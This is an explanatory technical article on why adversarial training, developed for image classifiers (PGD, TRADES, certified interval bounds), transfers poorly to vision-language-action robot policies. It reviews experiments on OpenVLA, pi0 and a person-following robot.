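# Why adversarial training is hard to transfer from image classifiers to vision-language-action robot policies

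## Adversarial training on image classifiers, and what a robot policy changes

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network fail. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and it is still the standard defence there against deliberate tampering. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and it outputs movements for a robot arm. Altered pictures can mislead a VLA policy much as they can mislead a classifier, but adversarial training has had mixed results on VLA policies so far. Understanding why requires knowing what the method does on a classifier and how much the nature of the classification task helps it work.

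### Adversarial examples and the worst-case objective

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two research groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by using optimisation to find a harmful change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example", meaning an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong output. The limit matters because an attacker could otherwise repaint a horse as a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct output.

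A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People rarely notice such a change.

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters that make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter each picture first:

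$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta, x, y)\right], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The alteration is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations that the budget allows. $W$ is the worst loss that an allowed alteration can cause on one picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The formula, read from right to left, means that training first finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss most for each picture (the inner maximisation), then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses.

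If the worst loss on a picture is small, no allowed attack on that picture can succeed, which is a much stronger statement than resistance to some list of known attacks. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the worst loss of a large network exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

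The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

Suppose two of the 3,072 values in a photograph of a horse have brightness 120 and 64, the budget is 8, and the step length is 2. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, such as 123 and 57. If the gradient is positive for the first value and negative for the second, the first step moves them to 125 and 55. Because 55 is nine levels below the original 64, the projection returns it to 56. The gradient for the second value may then change sign, because the rest of the picture has changed too. If it does, the second value rises to 58 at the next step. The first value goes on to 127 and then to 128, the limit of its budget. Mądry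 and colleagues took seven such steps on CIFAR-10, which can move a value 14 levels, nearly the whole width of the allowed band.

After the seventh step, anyone would still see a horse in the picture, but the network's probability for "horse" may have fallen from 95% to 10%, raising the loss from 0.05 to 2.3. The optimiser changes the network's parameters only after this search, to lower the loss on the altered picture. The next time the same photograph comes up in training, the network has changed, and the search starts again from a new random point.

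Mądry and colleagues had two reasons to trust this crude search. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, also states that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst input gives a useful direction for updating the parameters. The group acknowledged that neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Brau and colleagues point out that a search that may miss the worst alteration gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Researchers can only test the finished network by attacking it and counting its mistakes.

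Shortening the search to a single step saves most of the computation but is risky. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on single-step examples at the larger perturbation budgets learned to recognise that narrow set of alterations and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong fast method that still collapses in half of its training runs. With an added safeguard, the method did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that needed several times the computation did better in that comparison.

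### TRADES and the present record

The original results were a large advance but far from a solution. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, asked whether the loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. They constructed a toy case in which it is not. Points lie on a line, and the correct label flips at intervals as short as the attacker's reach. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly then fails on every attacked one, since the attacker can always push a point across a border. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is wrong half the time, attacked or not. Their training method,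 TRADES, makes the balance adjustable:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second compares the network's output on the clean picture, $f_\theta(x)$, with its output on the worst altered version $x'$ within the budget, without using the label. A larger $1/\lambda$ gives the second term more weight. On a mid-sized network, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $1/\lambda$ at 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% accuracy on clean pictures and 56.61% under attack.

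Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report the current best CIFAR-10 robustness result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They kept the TRADES loss and trained a larger network on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
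|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two older defences score a little lower here than in their own papers because AutoAttack is a stronger attack than 20 steps of PGD. A stronger attack also lowered a score at the top of the table. MeanSparse, a later add-on to the record model, first scored 75.28%, but a better-aimed attack reduced that to 73.10%, which is lower than the record model's score without the add-on.

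### What robustness costs a classifier

Robust models usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, and papers tend to understate the loss because they seldom report an undefended network's accuracy beside their own. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 points on the much larger ImageNet at half the budget. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points and the other two hardly change. The record model, at 93.68%, does much better than these averages, but it needed 300 million extra pictures.

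Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that matching human accuracy under attack would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors they considered. In their fitted curves, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%.

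The protection also tends to stop near the edge of the budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network of Mądry and colleagues held up well as far as the training budget and failed sharply soon after. Budgets can also be measured in other ways, such as by the overall length of the alteration instead of the largest change to any one value, and the digit network kept considerable resistance to attacks measured by length. Ten leading CIFAR-10 models fared worse when *Auto-ART* (2026) tested them against several kinds of attack, the worst of which left them 23.5 points lower on average.

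### Adversarial training and augmentation

Many projects train on randomly altered inputs, adding noise, changing the brightness or shifting the picture, without searching for the most harmful alteration. This is called augmentation. It helps against accidental disturbances in camera images but does very little against an attacker. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has the same small influence on the loss. If an attacker moves every value by eight levels in the harmful direction, the effects of all 3,072 changes add up. If each direction is random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical net effect equals that of about 55 changes, the square root of 3,072. The random alteration is just as large in every pixel but does roughly one fifty-fifth of the damage.

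Experimental results support this. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods, including one from 2016 that trained networks to give consistent answers under random Gaussian noise. It classified 94.64% of clean images correctly, but only 0.15% of images under a PGD attack.

Robotics papers do not always distinguish adversarial training from data augmentation. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, cite work that uses generative adversarial networks, a pair of networks trained in competition, to produce extra training pictures, for example by turning day scenes into night scenes. "Adversarial" there refers to how the picture generator learned. The method does not search for pictures on which the robot would fail, so it is augmentation. Some methods combine both. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs a PGD search over disturbances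 to the robot's actions, but for the inputs it trains the policy to act consistently over a set of ready-made disturbances. The algorithm picks the most harmful kind of input disturbance from that set, which is a much weaker search than following the gradient to the worst single picture. When a paper reports that adversarial training helped a robot or failed to, it helps to check whether the training included an inner maximisation and, if so, over which variable.

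### Why the recipe suits classifiers

One reason adversarial training suits image classification is that the correct answer usually stays the same when the picture is altered. A horse is still a horse after a change of eight brightness levels, so the trainer can alter the picture and keep the label. There are exceptions. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. People therefore score only about 90% on such pictures, close to the level at which the fitted curves for networks flatten out.

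The loss is also closely tied to the error that training is meant to prevent. Classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half, so the classification must be right. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore reduces the number of successful attacks almost directly.

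Testing is also simple, because the classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next, so accuracy is just a count over independent cases. The attacker can act only through the pixels, where small changes are possible and gradients exist. Nearly everyone also uses the same attack budget of eight levels, which is arbitrary but allows results from 2017 and 2024 to be compared.

### From camera image to motor command

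Much like an image classifier, a VLA policy starts with a visual encoder, which turns each camera image into a series of vectors. A language model then processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction. Unlike a classifier, the policy ends in an action head, which produces motor commands. The policies learn mostly by behaviour cloning, in which people record demonstrations of a task, usually by steering the robot themselves, and the model is trained to copy the recorded movements. Two designs of action head recur in the experiments on robustness.

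OpenVLA, an open-source model with about seven billion parameters, represents robot movements as text tokens. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the steps. At each moment, the model receives a single colour image and the instruction. Its visual encoder, which combines the existing image networks SigLIP and DINOv2, turns the image into vectors that go into the language model Llama 2. The model then emits seven tokens, which *SCALE* (2026) lists: three for the shift of the robot's hand along the x, y and z axes, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. Each token names one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. If that range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide and a shift of 0.30 falls into bin 166. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains that Llama's vocabulary had no room for 256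 new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 it used least. Training uses the cross-entropy loss on the action tokens, the same loss as in a classifier.

An attacker can treat OpenVLA as seven classifiers in a row and use the formulas above almost unchanged. But the bins have an order that the loss ignores. If the demonstration has bin 166, then for a given probability on 166 the loss is the same whether the model's top choice is 167, which is nearly the same movement, or 12, which is a large movement in the opposite direction. Exact-bin accuracy can therefore miss improvements in how close the predictions are. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) reports that after further training on a wider range of instructions, OpenVLA hit the exact bin slightly less often but landed within five bins of it considerably more often.

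The policy π0 outputs continuous numbers. They form an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. π0 typically takes two or three images as input, while OpenVLA takes one. According to *π0* (2024), the policy combines an existing vision-language model, PaliGemma, with a separate action expert of 300 million parameters, for a total of 3.3 billion.

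The action expert works by flow matching. During training one takes a demonstrated chunk $A^1$, draws random noise $A^0$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A^1 + (1-\tau)A^0, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. The action expert takes the mixture, the images and the instruction as input and predicts the straight-line velocity from noise to demonstration, $A^1 - A^0$. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and true velocity. (Guo and colleagues write the velocity with the opposite sign.) For a single number in the chunk, let the noise be −0.4 and the demonstrated value 0.6. At $\tau = 0.25$ the mixture is −0.15 and the correct velocity is 1. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration to mix in, so the policy starts from fresh noise. It moves a small way along the velocity the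 action expert predicts, then repeats this with a new prediction. With ten steps of 0.1, a perfect model would carry −0.4 to 0.6. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports that the developers trained π0 on seven robot configurations and more than 68 tasks.

The same experiments include two relatives of π0. π0.5 keeps the flow-matching design but, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes, adds training on more varied data so that the policy copes better in unfamiliar places. π0-FAST uses tokens, as OpenVLA does, but it produces them differently, by compressing a whole action chunk into a token sequence of variable length, much as an image format compresses a picture. According to *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), the main advantage of tokens is that developers can reuse the training machinery of language models unchanged.

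Most of the comparisons take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It was designed to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, so its first three suites each vary one thing. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but the objects are placed differently (*LIBERO*, 2023). The Object suite changes the object the robot must handle. The Goal suite keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them. The fourth suite used in VLA papers, called Long or LIBERO-10, mixes all of these variations in longer tasks. Each suite has ten tasks, as *SemanticVLA* (2025) confirms for the VLA version. Policies are scored by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Clean success is the success rate when nothing is disturbed.

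### What replaces each condition in a robot

The training label for a robot policy is a recorded movement, and Guo and colleagues assume that it stays correct as long as a disturbance leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged. This is reasonable for camera noise, but it fails when the disturbance acts on the world or on the robot. If something knocks the arm sideways, the right next movement changes, and the demonstrations may contain no example of it. Often, more than one movement is right. A gripper can reach a bowl from the left or from the right, and π0 uses flow matching partly because it can represent several distinct good actions. The inner maximisation does not account for this. It may find an image that makes the policy switch from one good approach to the other, which produces a high loss, and the training step then corrects a switch that was not a mistake.

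The training loss is also a less direct measure of failure for a robot policy than for an image classifier. A robot fails when the bowl ends up on the floor, and neither the token loss nor the squared velocity error has a threshold below which success is certain. An error of a given size may be harmless while the arm crosses empty space but ruin the task as the gripper closes. Before VLA policies existed, Lechner and colleagues argued that accuracy on recorded data may not reflect how a robot performs, because stability matters most in some applications and following a route closely matters most in others. However, a pilot study by Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between flow-matching loss and success rate, so the loss is a fair guide to how well a policy does overall. Adversarial training depends on a separate question, which is whether the image with the highest loss is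 also the one most likely to make the robot fail.

Unlike an image classifier's test cases, the frames a robot policy receives are not independent. The robot works in a closed loop, so each action changes what the policy sees next, and small errors can build up over a task. When the policy outputs actions in chunks, one misread image determines several movements before the policy processes another. An attacker can also choose when to interfere. Good results on separate frames therefore don't show that a defence will work over a whole task.

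Disturbances to a robot policy are also not limited to pixels. Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances in four groups, affecting the camera images, the instruction, the surroundings and the actions. PGD suits the images and the actions because they are numeric. It can shift a pixel by eight brightness levels, but it can't do the same to a word, so an attack on the instruction has to swap whole words or tokens. Setting a single budget for all four groups would require deciding how many brightness levels are equivalent to one synonym swap.

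Robot policies are also much larger models. The largest network in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues had 316 million parameters, about a tenth as many as π0, and the usual ten-step search for an adversarial input would multiply the already large amount of compute needed for training. With a flow-matching policy, the trainer must also choose whether to attack the training loss or the movement the robot will actually make. Raising the loss at one value of $\tau$ takes one evaluation of the action expert per search step. Attacking the movement takes several times as much compute, because the gradient must be followed back through every step from noise to action. Classifiers benefited most from hundreds of millions of synthetic images, but robot policies have no ready equivalent, because each new image would need a correct movement to go with it.

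Finally, there is no agreed perturbation budget for robot policies. A limit of eight levels per pixel suits an attacker who can edit the camera's data stream. An attacker who only has access to the room can put up a printed patch, which covers a small part of the view but can change the pixels there by any amount. Harmless events can exceed the limit too. If the camera slips slightly on its mount, thousands of pixel values change by far more than eight levels, even though the bowl has not moved. Guo and colleagues express the strength of each disturbance as a percentage of the largest value it could take, which allows comparison within their own experiments. Other groups use other measures, so two success rates under attack may involve attackers of quite different strength, even if both come from the same LIBERO suite.

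## A person-following robot: adversarial training before VLA models

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues tried adversarial training on a physical robot controlled by two small networks and concluded that the method was not ready for robot learning. They ran an experiment on each network and proved a theorem meant to explain the results. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, although a 2022 follow-up reached a different result for one of the networks.

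### The robot and its two networks

The robot is a four-wheeled carrier with a colour camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with a laser. A person switches it on with a gesture. It then follows that person at a distance of about a metre until another gesture switches it off.

One network classifies gestures. It is a ResNet50, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which the group fine-tuned on 1,825 pictures to distinguish "enable", "disable" and "idle". The other network controls the robot's movement. It has nine layers, takes the 541 distances of one LiDAR scan as input, and outputs one of seven commands: stay, forward, forward left, forward right, backward, backward left or backward right. Its training set had 2,705 labelled scans.

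Both networks are classifiers, so continuous actions cannot explain any harm adversarial training did to this robot. However, unlike an ordinary image classifier, the robot works in a closed loop.

### The gesture network

For the gesture network, the group used the fast gradient sign method, a single-step search that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. They set that maximum to 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels, well below the usual 8. The group then tested the robot in seven scenarios without an attacker, including one where the operator wore a surgical mask and another where the camera faced direct sunlight. They counted a misread gesture only if it switched the robot on or off.

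| Training budget | Accuracy on attacked training pictures | Accuracy on clean validation pictures | Unwanted switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The 18 mistakes at budget 2 occurred across all seven scenarios. Mathias Lechner, the lead author, told the technology site TechTalks that the network "sporadically turned the robot on and off" without any command (*Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021)).

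The defence failed even on the training pictures, where accuracy under attack was 32.5%. About 45% of the pictures in this dataset show the idle gesture, so a network that always predicted "idle" would have scored higher. At budget 2, adversarial training therefore reduced clean accuracy without adding robustness. That is a risk of adversarial training, but this result is little evidence of how much clean accuracy is lost when the training works.

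The gesture network's failure doesn't look like one caused by single-step training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes the typical failure of single-step training as a sudden collapse to near-zero robustness while clean accuracy stays high. The gesture network lost clean accuracy, and it failed against the same kind of attack it had trained on. Single-step training also seems safer when the network has already been trained on other images. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports no collapse when small parts of a pretrained image model were fine-tuned this way at budgets below 16 levels.

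A more likely cause is that the group fine-tuned only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting such a small dataset. The many earlier layers were frozen, so an altered picture distorts their output as much as it did before the training. The last layers have to identify the gesture from those distorted features.

### Certified limits on the driving network

The driving network could run into a person, so here the group wanted a guarantee. They defined sets of scans that contain an obstacle and required a safe command for every scan in each set. They call a set together with its required label a safety domain, and the method safety-domain training:

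$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j} L(\theta, x, z_j)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the $n$ recorded scans. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, averages the worst loss in each of the $k$ safety domains $D_j$, where the required label is $z_j$. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the first term is absent and each domain is the set of perturbed versions of one training picture that the budget allows.

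There are 240 domains, one for each of 240 rays in the middle of the scan. Safety level 0 is ordinary training. At level 1, a domain contains every scan in which three neighbouring rays measure at most 20 cm and all the other rays measure anything up to 3 metres. Level 2 requires only one ray to measure at most 20 cm, and level 3 also lets the other rays measure up to 4 metres. At levels 1 to 3, the only permitted outputs are "stay" and the three backward commands.

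PGD could search such a set for the worst scan but might not find it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found an allowed alteration that made the network classify the image as a "two".

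Their alternative, interval bound propagation, calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. Each input interval has a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $r$. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$ changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Suppose one LiDAR reading lies between 0 and 0.2 metres and another between 0 and 3. These ranges have centres of 0.1 and 1.5, and their half-widths are the same numbers. A neuron that computes twice the first reading, minus the second, plus 0.5 has a centre of −0.8 and a half-width of 1.7, so its value lies between −2.5 and 0.9. If the next operation replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.9. The calculation continues in this way to the output. If the highest possible score of every forward command is below the lowest possible score of "stay", no scan in the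 domain can send the robot forward. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

However, the ranges can be much too wide. If two neurons both pass on the second reading unchanged, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives the difference a range from −3 to 3. Training on such bounds therefore penalises some safe networks because the method cannot prove that they are safe.

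| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to drive around boxes and down a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed at both of these tasks and also failed to pass through a gate. Each scenario has only one recorded outcome, so the difference between five and four completions means little, but the fall from seven to zero is clear.

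The group could still construct a scan that made the undefended network output "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. Networks at level 1 and above are provably immune to this attack. However, Lechner told TechTalks that the group never saw the robot crash with the undefended network. In these trials, the guarantee removed a danger that only an attacker could have caused, but it left the robot unable to do ordinary tasks that it could otherwise do.

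At levels 1 and 2, the network fitted its training scans about as well as the undefended one but did worse on new scans, which suggests that 2,705 scans were too few. The problem at level 3 seems to be different, because the network did not fit even the training scans. The scans are spread evenly over the seven commands, four of which do not move the robot forward. A network that never chose a forward command but got everything else right would score four sevenths, or 57.1%, almost exactly the training accuracy at level 3. The level 3 network had probably learned never to drive forward, which meets every safety requirement but leaves the robot unable to follow anyone.

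Raising the upper limit on the other rays' readings from 3 metres to 4 hardly changes which commands are safe, but it widens nearly every input interval by a third. The collapse at level 3 may therefore come more from the loose bounds than from the safety requirement.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that image classifiers trained on interval bounds are still generally far less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones, with little progress at larger perturbation budgets since 2018. They also found that researchers had tuned the older methods poorly. With better tuning, one of these methods gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published result at a small budget. Better tuning might also have recovered some of the eight points that the robot's network lost at level 1, but probably not all of them.

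### Three kinds of error and a theorem

The 2021 paper tries to predict which mistakes such training will cause. Lechner and colleagues call a prediction wrong when its loss exceeds a chosen threshold, and they define three patterns:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above the threshold, while every other input within a small distance has a loss below it. A robot that misreads one frame in a steady video makes an error of this kind.
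- A systematic error is a loss above the threshold on every input, such as a constant steering offset might cause.
- A conditional error is a region of inputs in which the average loss is above the threshold, while the average over all other inputs is below it.

The group classified the gesture mistakes as transient because they occurred in all the scenarios. This evidence is indirect, since the definition concerns neighbouring frames and a mistake could recur across many similar frames in every scenario. The evidence for conditional errors in the driving network is stronger, because the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only during forward movement, and the stricter networks also failed in every scenario where a less strict one did.

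The theorem states that after safety-domain training the expected loss inside the safety domains is no higher than the expected loss outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L \mid x \in \textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid x \notin \textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\right]$$

The proof compares the average losses inside and outside the safety domains with a number $\delta$, the worst loss that the finished network may have anywhere in a safety domain. The average inside is at most $\delta$ because an average cannot exceed the worst case. The group assumes that the training loss is at least $\delta$ and that the loss on new data is no lower than the training loss, so the average outside is at least $\delta$.

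The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the training loss is at least $\delta$. The group introduces it to exclude tasks that are trivial to fit, but the level 1 network fitted 99.7% of its training scans, so its loss on them may have been very small. The argument also has a gap, because the assumption concerns the total loss, including the safety term, while the proof requires the ordinary loss alone to be at least $\delta$. With $\delta$ = 0.05, an ordinary loss of 0.01 and a weighted safety term of 0.05 give a total of 0.06, which satisfies the assumption even though the ordinary loss is too low for the proof.

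Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that safety training does harm, because it compares one network's losses on two sets of scans and does not compare that network with one trained in the ordinary way. Suppose ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.4 on obstacle scans and 0.1 on all others. If safety training lowers the loss on obstacle scans to 0.05 and leaves the loss on other scans unchanged, the theorem's conclusion holds even though the robot has only improved.

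A further argument does make the comparison. It assumes that distant inputs do not affect each other's loss and that retraining a network leaves its errors roughly unchanged. If so, any input that safety training made worse must lie within some distance $K$ of a safety domain. (The printed inequality puts the errors at least $K$ away, which contradicts the text and appears to be a slip.) But the paper gives no value for $K$, and the first assumption is doubtful because a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs. The paper also notes that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional errors and infers that adversarial training can lead to them, but a tendency towards conditional errors does not establish a tendency towards each special case.

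The theory also leaves out time, because it averages the loss over a fixed distribution of inputs. TechTalks gives the example of two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time, one sporadically and the other several times in a row. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, 5% could mean one bad command every two seconds or a full second of bad commands in every twenty. Only the second pattern is likely to cause a crash, but the two are equivalent under the theorem. Lechner himself called the theoretical contribution "limited". The evidence about closed-loop behaviour comes entirely from the robot trials.

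### The 2022 follow-up

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks, two from the carrier robot and one with a simulated car. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to the parameters during training. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

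The gesture results are better than that conclusion suggests. This time the group fine-tuned all the layers and tested the networks with a multi-step attack. A ResNet50 trained at budget 2 classified 98.7% of clean validation pictures correctly, and 96.0% under attack at the same budget. Without adversarial training, the figures were 99.5% and 49.5%. The same architecture had scored only 71.9% on clean pictures in 2021, so a robust network was possible on this task after all. The follow-up also started from differently pretrained weights, so fine-tuning all the layers may not explain the whole improvement.

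Adversarial training's effect on accuracy became clear when the surroundings changed. The group took 459 new pictures at another time and place, because the old validation pictures came from the same sessions as the training data. On the new pictures, adversarial training at budget 2 reduced the ResNet50's accuracy from 93.5% to 76.0%. The largest transformer, with 304 million parameters, showed no such drop. Its accuracy on the new pictures was 85.9% after ordinary training and 89.6% after adversarial training at budget 2, a difference within the spread between training runs. Its accuracy under attack rose from 74.7% to 97.6%. A smaller transformer with ordinary training did best on the new pictures, at 94.1%, so choosing the robust model would mean 4.5 points less accuracy on those pictures but a much larger gain under attack. At budget 8, however, no model exceeded 55% on the new pictures.

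For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues increased the number of parameters from 360,000 to 5.7 million. At safety level 1, this raised validation accuracy from 75.1% to 78.7%, still short of the 80% they estimated the robot needs. The widest network reached 85.2% with ordinary training, so the remaining loss was 6.5 points, about twice the 3.6 points gained from the extra width. At level 3, the extra width gained about 2 points and the remaining loss was 31. The paper's phrase "order of magnitude" therefore fits the strictest level but not the mildest. The abstract uses the phrase to compare the accuracy loss with the robustness gained, while the introduction uses it to compare the loss with the improvements from the newer methods, which is closer to what the LiDAR figures measure.

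The simulated car experiment gives the strongest support for the pessimistic conclusion. The car's network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image. This prediction is a single continuous number, so it is closer to a VLA policy's output than the carrier robot's commands are. A human driver recorded the training data in summer and winter. Each model then drove 200 simulated runs in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night, and the group counted how often the car left the road.

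Most models with ordinary training completed all the summer and winter runs without a crash. After adversarial training at the larger budgets, none could drive safely, although the large convolutional network and the transformer performed best. No adversarially trained model could handle the autumn or night runs. Nobody attacked the car in these runs, so they show how much the defence harms normal driving but not how well it protects against attacks. A defence need not do this much harm in robot learning. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) defended a VLA policy, and its success rate without attacks fell by less than two points on average.

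## Worst-case noise on continuous actions: RobustVLA

The simulated car's network predicted one continuous number, whereas a VLA policy such as π0 predicts several numbers for each of 50 future moments. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the inner maximisation to such outputs. Its method, RobustVLA, fine-tunes π0 or OpenVLA on the most harmful small change to each demonstrated movement, and on disturbed camera images and instructions. Both policies became more reliable under 17 kinds of disturbance, and π0 lost almost none of its ordinary performance. However, most of the improvement came from training on the disturbed inputs, and the group never ran an optimised attack on the finished policies.

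### A loss without a correct class

For a continuous action, the loss is the distance between the policy's output and the one movement a person recorded, so the inner maximisation can only increase that distance. Whether a larger distance means a worse movement depends on the task and the moment.

A policy that always fails can have a lower average squared error than one that always succeeds. Suppose a gripper has to pass a bottle, and half the demonstrations go round it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A policy that always goes left succeeds every time, but its squared error is 0 on half the demonstrations and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. A policy that outputs 0 knocks the bottle over every time, and its average squared error is 1.

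Flow matching reduces the problem because the policy can produce either route. *MARS Policy* (2026) explains that the learned velocity is still an average over the valid movements, and that the variety comes from the random noise each movement starts from. But the training loss still compares the network's prediction with one demonstration at a time, so where a noisy mixture could belong to either route, even the best possible prediction has a loss above zero. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions how far such policies learn several distinct movements on popular benchmarks, so the problem may be smaller in benchmark results than in theory.

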